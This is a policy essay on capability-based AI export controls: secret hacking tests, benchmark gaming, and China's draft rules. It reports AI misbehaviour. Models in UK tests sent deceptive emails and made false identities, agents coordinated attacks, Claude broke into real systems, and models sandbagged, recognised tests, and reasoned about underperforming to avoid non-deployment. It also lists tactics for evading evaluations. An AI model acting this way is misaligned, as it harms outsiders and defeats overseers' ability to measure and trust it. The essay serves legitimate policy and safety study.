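During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials asked companies to submit versions close to release, which should make the results more accurate, because an early version may be much weaker than the final product. Employees' access would also be limited. As Nolan (2026) describes it in the Fortune newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the limit seems to cover the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most proposals for regulation have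 ignored.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might include open models later. The exclusion makes little sense if the purpose is to find dangerous abilities, since a model is no less able to break into a network when its weights are published. An early review is arguably more useful for an open model, because its developer can't withdraw it after release.

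A practical reason for leaving out open models is that a voluntary American review was never likely to attract Chinese laboratories, which publish many of the strongest ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." That reason doesn't apply to American open models. Nolan reports that some of their makers are also unhappy about being left out, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

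The framework's effect on exports is unknown. One unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether a developer in the programme may share its model with foreign governments.

### The case for measuring ability

A limit on training compute applies to all large models, whatever they can do. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, even if it could only forecast the weather. A hacking test would quickly show that such a model can't hack. The same test could also identify a small model that was good at breaking into networks but was trained with too little compute to reach the limit.

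A well-chosen test also stays useful longer than a compute limit, because a model that can take over a hospital's computers is equally dangerous however little compute it took to train. Officials can run the same test on foreign models that are already available, which they must do if they want to control only models that add to the danger those foreign models already pose.

Anthropic's decision in April is good evidence that tests can reveal useful information. The company found that an early version of Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic could not have learned this from a count of training operations, which would have shown only that the model was large. The company delayed the public release and gave Mythos to about 150 organisations that could start fixing the flaws.

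### One model and a pass mark of 70 per cent

Even an honestly run test can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agency has a large bank of tasks that each require a model to break into a test computer. It picks 100 at random and gives the model one attempt at each. Any model that completes 70 or more gets the label.

An invented model called Egret would complete 68 per cent of the whole bank, so it should fall just short. But the agency sees only 100 tasks, and some selections are easier than others. The usual size of the resulting error is:

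Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. For Egret, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100), or about 4.7 percentage points, so its score would fall from 59 to 77 in about 95 per cent of tests. Egret might score 66 on one test and 72 on the next, and it has about a 38 per cent chance of getting the label on any one test.

The agency can reduce this error by using more tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and Egret's chance of getting the label falls to about 9 per cent.

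Now suppose the testers gave Egret only a basic command line. A foreign buyer adds a debugger and a program that automatically searches for crashes. Egret then completes a quarter of the tasks it used to fail, which raises its true success rate from 68 to 76 per cent.

| Tools | True success rate | Chance of the label with 100 tasks | Chance of the label with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68% | About 38% | About 9% |
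| Better | 76% | About 93% | Over 99% |

The weights are the same in both rows. Using more tasks makes the problem worse here, because the agency becomes more certain that Egret is below the line even though a well-equipped buyer would have a model above it.

The agency could allow for this by lowering the pass mark to 60 for tests with basic tools. Egret would then get the label about 96 per cent of the time. But a weaker model with a true rate of 58 per cent would also get it in about 38 per cent of tests, even though the same improvement in tools would raise its rate only to 68.5 per cent. Officials have to decide whether it is worse to miss a capable model or to label a weaker one. There is a good argument for the lower mark when the export is a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

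### Finding a model's full ability

In real tests, changes in tools and effort can shift results by far more than eight percentage points. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten imitation networks of 25 to 50 computers. Leading models of the time could not carry out attacks across them, even with the best existing prompts. The researchers then added software that turned general instructions, such as "scan this network", into exact commands. With it, models achieved at least some of the attack's goals in nine of the ten networks, and even small, cheap models achieved all of the goals in five.

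A tester who stopped after the first experiment would have reported that the models were no threat to such networks. The tester would have been right about those prompts but would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with the same models.

Results also improve with spending. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on a simulated company network where a complete attack took 32 steps. Raising the limit for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest limit. An attacker could get these gains with more money and no extra skill, so a test with a small budget measures what an attacker with little money can do.

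Government testers try to remove the obvious obstacles among these. According to NIST (2026), developers often give CAISI, its testing centre within the Commerce Department, versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Otherwise a refusal to help would look like an inability to help. These are clearly the right versions to test for an export control on weights, because anyone who has the weights can usually train the refusals away.

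Deciding whether to test with safeguards on is harder for remote access, because the customer gets the model with its safeguards on. Testing without them exaggerates what most customers can do, but a test that leaves them on misses what the model can do after someone finds a bypass, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute is now adding network controls. These are necessary, but a test without internet access may not reveal everything a model could do online.

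Testing one copy of a model at a time can also miss what several copies can do together. In August, OpenAI researchers described agents that got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, then shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that abilities increasingly come from such groups of models and from the tools they can reach, and that no current policy adequately reviews them. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but OpenAI's account supports it.

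A model can also become more capable after the test if the developer trains it further, or if customers build better tools for it or learn better ways to instruct it. A government test before release lasts at most 30 days, while attackers can experiment for as long as people use the model. The score is therefore best read as a minimum of what the model can do. Officials could require a new test after any substantial update, but they would then have to decide which updates are substantial, as they would under a trigger based on release dates.

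### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of AI programming. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a program checks each answer. In 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers screen the problems for fairness, which is why the name includes "Verified".

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). One reason was that models had seen some of the problems during training. The projects and the human programmers' solutions are public, so a model could reproduce an answer it would not have found on its own.

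The other reason was that many of the automatic checks were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the checks for at least 59 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16 per cent of the whole test, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might have scored only about 84 per cent.

Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, and faulty checks make it look worse. These faults don't necessarily cancel out, because a model that has memorised the expected answer benefits from the leak and also passes the faulty check. If a licence had depended on scoring above 80 per cent, the test might have identified the models that had memorised the most answers.

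A test can also become too easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had scored close to 100 per cent on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. Such a test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not whether the next model is slightly or vastly more dangerous. The NSA can keep its tasks out of training data more easily than the makers of a public benchmark can, but it will still have to write harder ones regularly, and a score of 70 per cent on a new set may not mean the same as it did on the old one.

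### From a score to real damage

A hacking score measures success only at the tasks the test's designers chose. In the UK institute's incident, for example, the models wrote to real software maintainers and tried to deceive them. A test that counted only flaws found in code would have missed this, although deception is one of the most common ways to break into a company's network.

The result also depends on how many attempts the scoring method allows. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in one time in five. It will probably fail a test that allows one attempt. A criminal who can try five times has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent, chance of getting in at least once, and may not care about the failures unless they alert the victim.

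Test scores can also exaggerate real effects. In early 2025, when models were already doing well on coding tests, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR let them use AI on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers expected AI to save time, but they took 19 per cent longer when it was allowed. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is a poor guide to how useful they are now, but it is still a good example of how much test scores can overstate the effect on people's work.

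A test of Claude alone could not have predicted how much the attackers in one real campaign would get out of it or how often they would fail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, mostly with standard hacking tools that anyone can download, so the group contributed largely by organising the attack. Yet the group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

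A test score can show, at most, that a model would give capable attackers substantial help. How much damage follows depends on the buyers and their victims. Officials could assess the buyers when they review licence applications, which is a good reason to keep the trigger for the export control simple.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify them. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent.

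A model that recognises a test might underperform deliberately, but recognition can also distort a result unintentionally. Hacking exercises nearly always contain a flaw, so a model that recognises the exercise can infer that there is one to find, an advantage that an attacker facing a real network doesn't have. Recognition can also lower a result, because a model might refuse a realistic request that it takes for an ethics test, although it would have complied with the same request from a customer.

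Models also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The results of those tests therefore reflect how the models act when they believe nobody can get hurt. They might be more cautious with a real customer, unless the customer told them it was an exercise.

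Testers can make exercises look more realistic, but they cannot easily tell when they have succeeded. METR had a similar difficulty in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

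METR was judging what the models might try to do, which is harder to test than whether they can break into a computer. Its doubt still applies to hacking scores, because a low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have scored high on the same test. METR's conclusion also rested largely on the models' limited abilities, so any mistake in measuring those would weaken it.

### Keeping the tests secret

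The best argument for classified tests is that nobody can train a model on tasks they haven't seen. SWE-bench Verified's problems leaked into training data because they were public. Secret tasks are also harder to prepare for deliberately, and the NSA may want to use attack methods it would rather not reveal to foreign governments.

But OpenAI found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. If the NSA's secret tests contain similar errors, a developer whose model is labelled by mistake will have little chance of discovering why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres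 already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

METR's review is some evidence that a checker with confidential access would help. Anthropic showed METR examples that the public version of the report left out, and METR concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Secrecy also makes planning difficult, because a developer who doesn't know the test or its pass mark can't predict whether a model will pass. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public limits with classified methods. For example, the government published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept its methods for assessing encryption secret. She suggests doing the same for AI, with published categories of dangerous ability, a written explanation for each decision and a right of appeal. She would also let the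 developer release the model if the review period ended without a decision.

The administration has kept much more than the test questions secret. "There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark," Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell, but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The order does not classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

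The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. That is plausible for a list of which companies have early access to a powerful hacking model, but harder to believe for every sentence in a seven-page description of the programme, because officials had already presented the programme to a roomful of companies.

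The secrecy also affects companies unequally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while firms outside the briefings don't know what it contains. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that such firms will stay out of the review because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish the framework.

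A company that is unsure whether its model qualifies for a voluntary programme can ask, but under an export control the same uncertainty could lead to prosecution. An exporter can't be expected to obey a limit it isn't allowed to know, so officials would have to tell each developer when a model had exceeded it. These notices would work much like the letter to Anthropic, except that they would be based on a measurement.

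A better design would publish the pass mark, the types of task and some worked examples, and keep only the live tasks secret. Developers could then estimate their own scores before deciding whether to release a model abroad. Those who disagreed with a result would still want a second test. If they could always keep the lower of the two scores, Egret with its better tools would escape the label about 13 per cent of the time instead of 7. Officials could avoid this by combining the results from both sets of tasks, which would also be more precise than either test alone.

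## How developers could game the tests

AI developers normally want high test scores, which help attract customers and investors. A capability trigger gives a developer near the limit a reason to score lower. Suppose a score of 70 or more on an agency's hacking test brings a licence requirement. The developer of Egret, the invented model that completes 76 per cent of the tasks with good tools, would want to advertise that result to customers but score below 70 on the agency's test.

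A company can't give customers and BIS entirely different accounts of its model. If it advertised Egret as the best tool for finding software flaws, it would struggle to persuade BIS that Egret was mediocre at hacking. It could advertise Egret's programming scores and leave out hacking, but officials might then wonder why a model that programs so well is so bad at hacking, since the skills overlap.

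No developer is known to have lowered a model's scores to escape an export control. This is only mildly reassuring, because no government has yet enforced one that depends on a score. The evidence that developers could game such tests comes from developers who inflated their scores, researchers who hid models' abilities in experiments, and a carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

### The Llama 4 dispute

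When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, on a public ranking called LMArena or Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

Meta earned its Arena score for Llama 4 with a different version from the one people could download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version to please human voters and should have made that clearer. Meta's launch text, also quoted by Willison, did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta had not mentioned that the results didn't apply to the public model. Neowin reported that Arena then tested the public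 version, which ranked below rivals that were months old.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account is therefore weaker evidence than one from the team would be, but it is consistent with what Arena found.

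A developer could try to avoid a capability trigger by giving the testers a weaker version of its model than the one it sells.

### Picking the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 release, analysed data on 2 million Arena contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main ranking and 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main ranking, and academic laboratories tested none.

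Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

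The usual formula for such ratings turns a lead of d points into a chance of winning a vote:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 38-point lead, the gap between the two larger versions, means winning about 55 per cent of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent.

How much developers gained from private testing is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests, equivalent to winning less than 52 per cent of votes, and said the advantage would vanish as new votes came in. It also correctly pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but this random variation is why picking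 the highest score works at all. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the ranking and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest result. This reply disappointed Willison. A developer can still look at its private scores first and then release the version that did best.

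Developers can also train for the ranking. Arena shares users' questions with the companies whose models answer them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent of comparisons on an automated test similar to Arena, up from 23.5 per cent without that data, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the automated test has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can change one score a lot with little change in the model's general ability.

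Arena has since tightened its rules, though developers may still test several versions in private. A developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one tested, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

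Under a capability trigger, a developer could run the test repeatedly and submit the lowest score. Egret's chance of escaping the trigger would rise from about 7 per cent with one set of 100 tasks to about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93^10) with ten sets and about 86 per cent with 27. The developer would not have to change the model, so officials would need to count every attempt.

### Experiments with hidden ability

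Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more direct method. *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when instructed, did worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. It also found that models could aim for a particular score, which would be useful to a developer whose model would otherwise score just above a limit.

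*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) credits that work with coining the term and describes a later experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model then did worse, and its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform.

There is much less evidence of models deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, without being prompted to. The UK's AI Security Institute had found none by the end of 2025, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the institute also searched records of its own past tests and found no sandbagging, though some models recognised a test or quietly avoided a task. But an export agency also has to worry about a developer that trains a model to do badly on the tests.

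In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch such a developer. One team at the institute prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability under test. The other three did not, but had unusual behaviours or features meant to cause false alarms. A second team received the models' weights and had 160 working hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

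The second team classified one model out of five correctly. It was confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. After another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

One of the honest models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The team was 95 per cent sure that this model was sandbagging, perhaps because it performed badly for its apparent size. Officials might also suspect Heron, the invented model whose developer used far more compute than necessary, of sandbagging.

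The game is a poor basis for estimating how often evaluators would fail in general, because it had only one team of detectors and both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same original model. But the first team was in much the same position as a dishonest developer, and it beat specialists who had more access than most outside testers get.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden its ability.

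An export agency may not need that proof. It could briefly train every model on correct answers, test it again and use the higher score. The developer might object that this measures what the model could become, but a foreign buyer with the weights could do the same training. The objection is stronger for remote access, because most customers can't retrain the model. The method also requires correct answers, which the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns are hard to write for messy, open-ended tasks.

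### Detecting a suspicious pattern of answers

Testers who can't open a model can look for an implausible pattern in its answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method that examiners use to detect cheating by people. It estimates the chance that a model passes a given question:

Chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If θ is 1 and a is 2, the model should pass an easy question (b = −1) about 98 per cent of the time and a hard one (b = 2) about 12 per cent of the time. It should fail the easy question and pass the hard one only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Several such pairs would suggest that the model was failing some questions on purpose.

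The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 models, then instructed models to change their behaviour during testing. They set the detection threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10 per cent of models that had not been given such instructions.

| How the model changed its answers | Caught by the pattern alone | Caught when testers also had past scores |
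|---|---|---|
| Only on some questions | 90–97% | 94–97% |
| On all questions | 35% | 94–97% |

A model that deliberately does uniformly worse often can't be detected from the pattern of its results alone, because it looks like a less capable model. Comparing its scores with its earlier ones would show the drop, but reviewers have no earlier scores for a model in its first export review unless the developer provides its own.

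These are good detection rates for easy cases. The test measured how often models refused harmful requests, not how well they can hack, and the researchers did not try it on models trained to evade it. False alarms are also a serious problem if cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 200 models change only some of their answers. At a 90 per cent detection rate, the agency would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 19 of the 190 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the developers under suspicion would be innocent.

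Asking a model whether it is sandbagging isn't enough to establish whether it is. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models that hadn't been trained to sandbag. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other ordinary models made no false confessions. An agency that relied on confessions would have wrongly accused Meta.

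### Lawful ways to score low

A developer can also get a low score without lying to anyone. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It compares the European Union's AI Act with older rules that companies learned to get around. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were stricter for passenger cars. The paper found little documented avoision of the AI Act by mid-2025, when much of the Act had yet to take effect.

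*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company might sandbag on tests, including making only a minimal effort, giving outside testers weaker versions of its models and not reporting results. Whether these practices are dishonest depends on what the rules require and what the company tells officials.

| Tactic | Dishonest? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to do badly under test | Yes | Testers with access to the weights |
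| Giving testers a weaker version and calling it the product | Yes | Comparing it with the version on sale |
| Withholding results that the rules require | Yes | Inspections and whistleblowers |
| Testing with basic tools and little effort | Not if the rules set no standard | A minimum standard of elicitation |
| Exporting only the weakest of several versions | No | None needed |
| Selling the model and its hacking tools separately | No | Testing them together |
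| Improving the model after the review | Not if the rules allow updates | Retesting |

A developer that exports only the weakest version of its model complies with the rule, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips, provided foreign customers actually get that version.

Splitting a product into a model and separate software is more troubling. In experiments by Singer and colleagues, such software let models attack networks they could not attack without it. A developer could submit the bare model for review, receive a low score, and sell the software as an ordinary security product. Officials would need to test the model with the software a buyer could add, including tools from other companies.

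The most awkward case is a developer that sincerely tries to remove a dangerous ability and fails. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt can leave the ability hidden but recoverable, so the model behaves like one that underperforms on tests on purpose. Officials would be right to control the model, but punishing the developer would discourage others from trying to remove dangerous abilities.

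### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a product that behaved differently under test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

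Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in results published in 2014, after fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year and admitted the truth in September 2015, after they refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties. Its total costs, including buying back cars, exceeded €30 billion.

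The scheme survived for about six years in an industry with detailed rules, experienced inspectors and an explicit ban on such "defeat devices". An export rule could similarly ban any feature that makes a model do worse when officials test it. But the road test worked because anyone with a car and the right instruments could repeat it. Nobody routinely measures how much hacking customers do with a model, and a customer who uses one to break into a network will not report it.

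### Defences and their costs

Independent testers with deep access are the strongest defence against a dishonest developer. The AI Security Institute found that its most promising methods needed more access than outside testers often get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes secure access for independent auditors and discusses the risks of companies paying their own auditors. Each additional group that handles the weights also gives spies another place to steal them.

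Politics can also restrict the choice of testers. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had reversed the request by October. While the request stood, American developers had reason to avoid the institute, whose researchers include some of the world's most experienced on sandbagging.

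Undisclosed tests are harder to prepare for, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built coding exercises that models could barely distinguish from real use, though the exercises covered only a few scenarios. Realistic tasks take more work to build, and they don't help if the developer knows which account belongs to the testers and connects it to a weaker model.

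Officials can deal with that by retesting after release through an ordinary customer account. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers from 16 online services with earlier answers from known models. With 500 questions per service, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An agency could use this method to check whether customers were getting the model it had reviewed. It would have to repeat the check after updates, and the check would come too late if the weights had already been exported.

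Requiring developers to disclose internal test results would give officials past scores, which make sandbagging easier to detect. Developers test their models throughout training and usually know them better than any outsider could. But if every alarming result could lead to a licence requirement, a developer might stop running tests likely to produce one. The rules would therefore also have to specify a minimum set of tests.

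Protecting whistleblowers can help expose gaming of the tests, which usually requires several people, including those who train the model and those who run the tests. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, protects some employees of leading developers who report catastrophic risks. An export rule could add rewards. It would also need a secure channel for reporting classified test results, which an employee could not lawfully take to a journalist. Some reports will be mistaken, and investigating them takes time from officials and honest companies.

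### When cheating pays

Ignoring reputation and conscience, a developer gains by cheating if:

Gain from avoiding control > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a licence requirement would cost Egret's developer $400 million in foreign sales, half of it profit. Avoiding control would then be worth $200 million. American export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If BIS could apply that to all the foreign sales, the maximum would be $800 million, and cheating would pay whenever the chance of detection was below 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected penalty would be only $80 million, and officials would have to raise the maximum above $2 billion or improve detection to remove the incentive.

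Employees have less reason than the company to take part in the scheme. Wilful violations are crimes that can bring up to 20 years in prison, and an engineer would receive only a small part of the $200 million. Personal liability is therefore a useful addition to corporate fines, especially if the engineer can report the scheme safely.

Officials can also reduce the gain from cheating by making controls less drastic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for an option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown like the one in June. If the maximum penalty stayed the same but a licence requirement meant only a short delay that cost the developer $10 million, cheating would stop paying once the chance of detection exceeded 1.25 per cent.

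Another approach is to make applicants pay in advance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a licence that companies buy for a fee and that gains value as evidence accumulates that their product complies. In one simulation with a fee of 15 units, the compliant company's licence grew to the maximum value of 250, while the non-compliant company's never gained enough value to recover the fee, so that company would do better not to apply. This works when a company must prove that its product does something well, but to avoid a capability trigger a company must show that its model can't do something, and a sandbagging model provides that evidence by deliberately failing tests.

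None of these penalties applies to the lawful tactics. If weak elicitation or selling a tool separately saves a developer $200 million and breaks no rule, the expected penalty is zero even if officials always detect the tactic. Companies are therefore likely to try such tactics first, and officials can stop them only by changing what the rule requires developers to test.

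## China's October 2026 draft: compute, size or a top-ten ranking

Under a draft China proposed on 16 October 2026, a developer would need a licence to export a large AI model's core technology if the model met any one of three criteria: training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the top ten in the world. For the third criterion, the government could use existing rankings instead of running its own tests.

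### A draft, and a duty already in force

The proposal is part of Announcement No. 48, in which China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology propose changes to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. The changes would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Companies need a licence to export restricted technology.

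The public could comment until 15 November. The new licence requirements take effect only when the ministries adopt a final version, and the announcement gives no date for that. The Ministry of Commerce took about a year to finish the revision it proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one it proposed in January 2025.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any technology in the draft, even if the export had already begun by that day. The duty applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement does not require the company to wait for approval.

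In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said registration would show officials what companies want to export and guard against risks in the meantime. Companies can still hurry to export before the final catalogue takes effect, but officials will know about those exports and may be able to intervene under other laws.

They intervened in this way with Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus said in August that it was independent again. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Nanfengchuang, 2026) describes the case as an important push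 towards formal controls. Under the registration duty, officials should hear about such a sale before it happens.

### Four Chinese models under the three tests

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. According to Nanfengchuang, a model with at least two trillion of them would be subject to export controls, whatever its training compute or rank. The compute limit of 10^26 operations is the same as the American Diffusion Rule's.

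The draft would also restrict a model of any size if the developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data", and would prohibit its export if the developer trained it on "core data", a more sensitive category.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026). Baidu says its closed model ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters.

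The figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is less certain. Nanfengchuang says only that the model has more than two trillion parameters. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8 without specifying the Max version. The same passage wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so the 3.5 trillion figure needs better support. Either figure would put the model over the limit.

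| Model | Parameters | Test it clearly meets | Weights | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Published | Published model exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Open version published | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | Size | Closed | Licence needed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank, according to Nanfengchuang | Published | Published model exempt |

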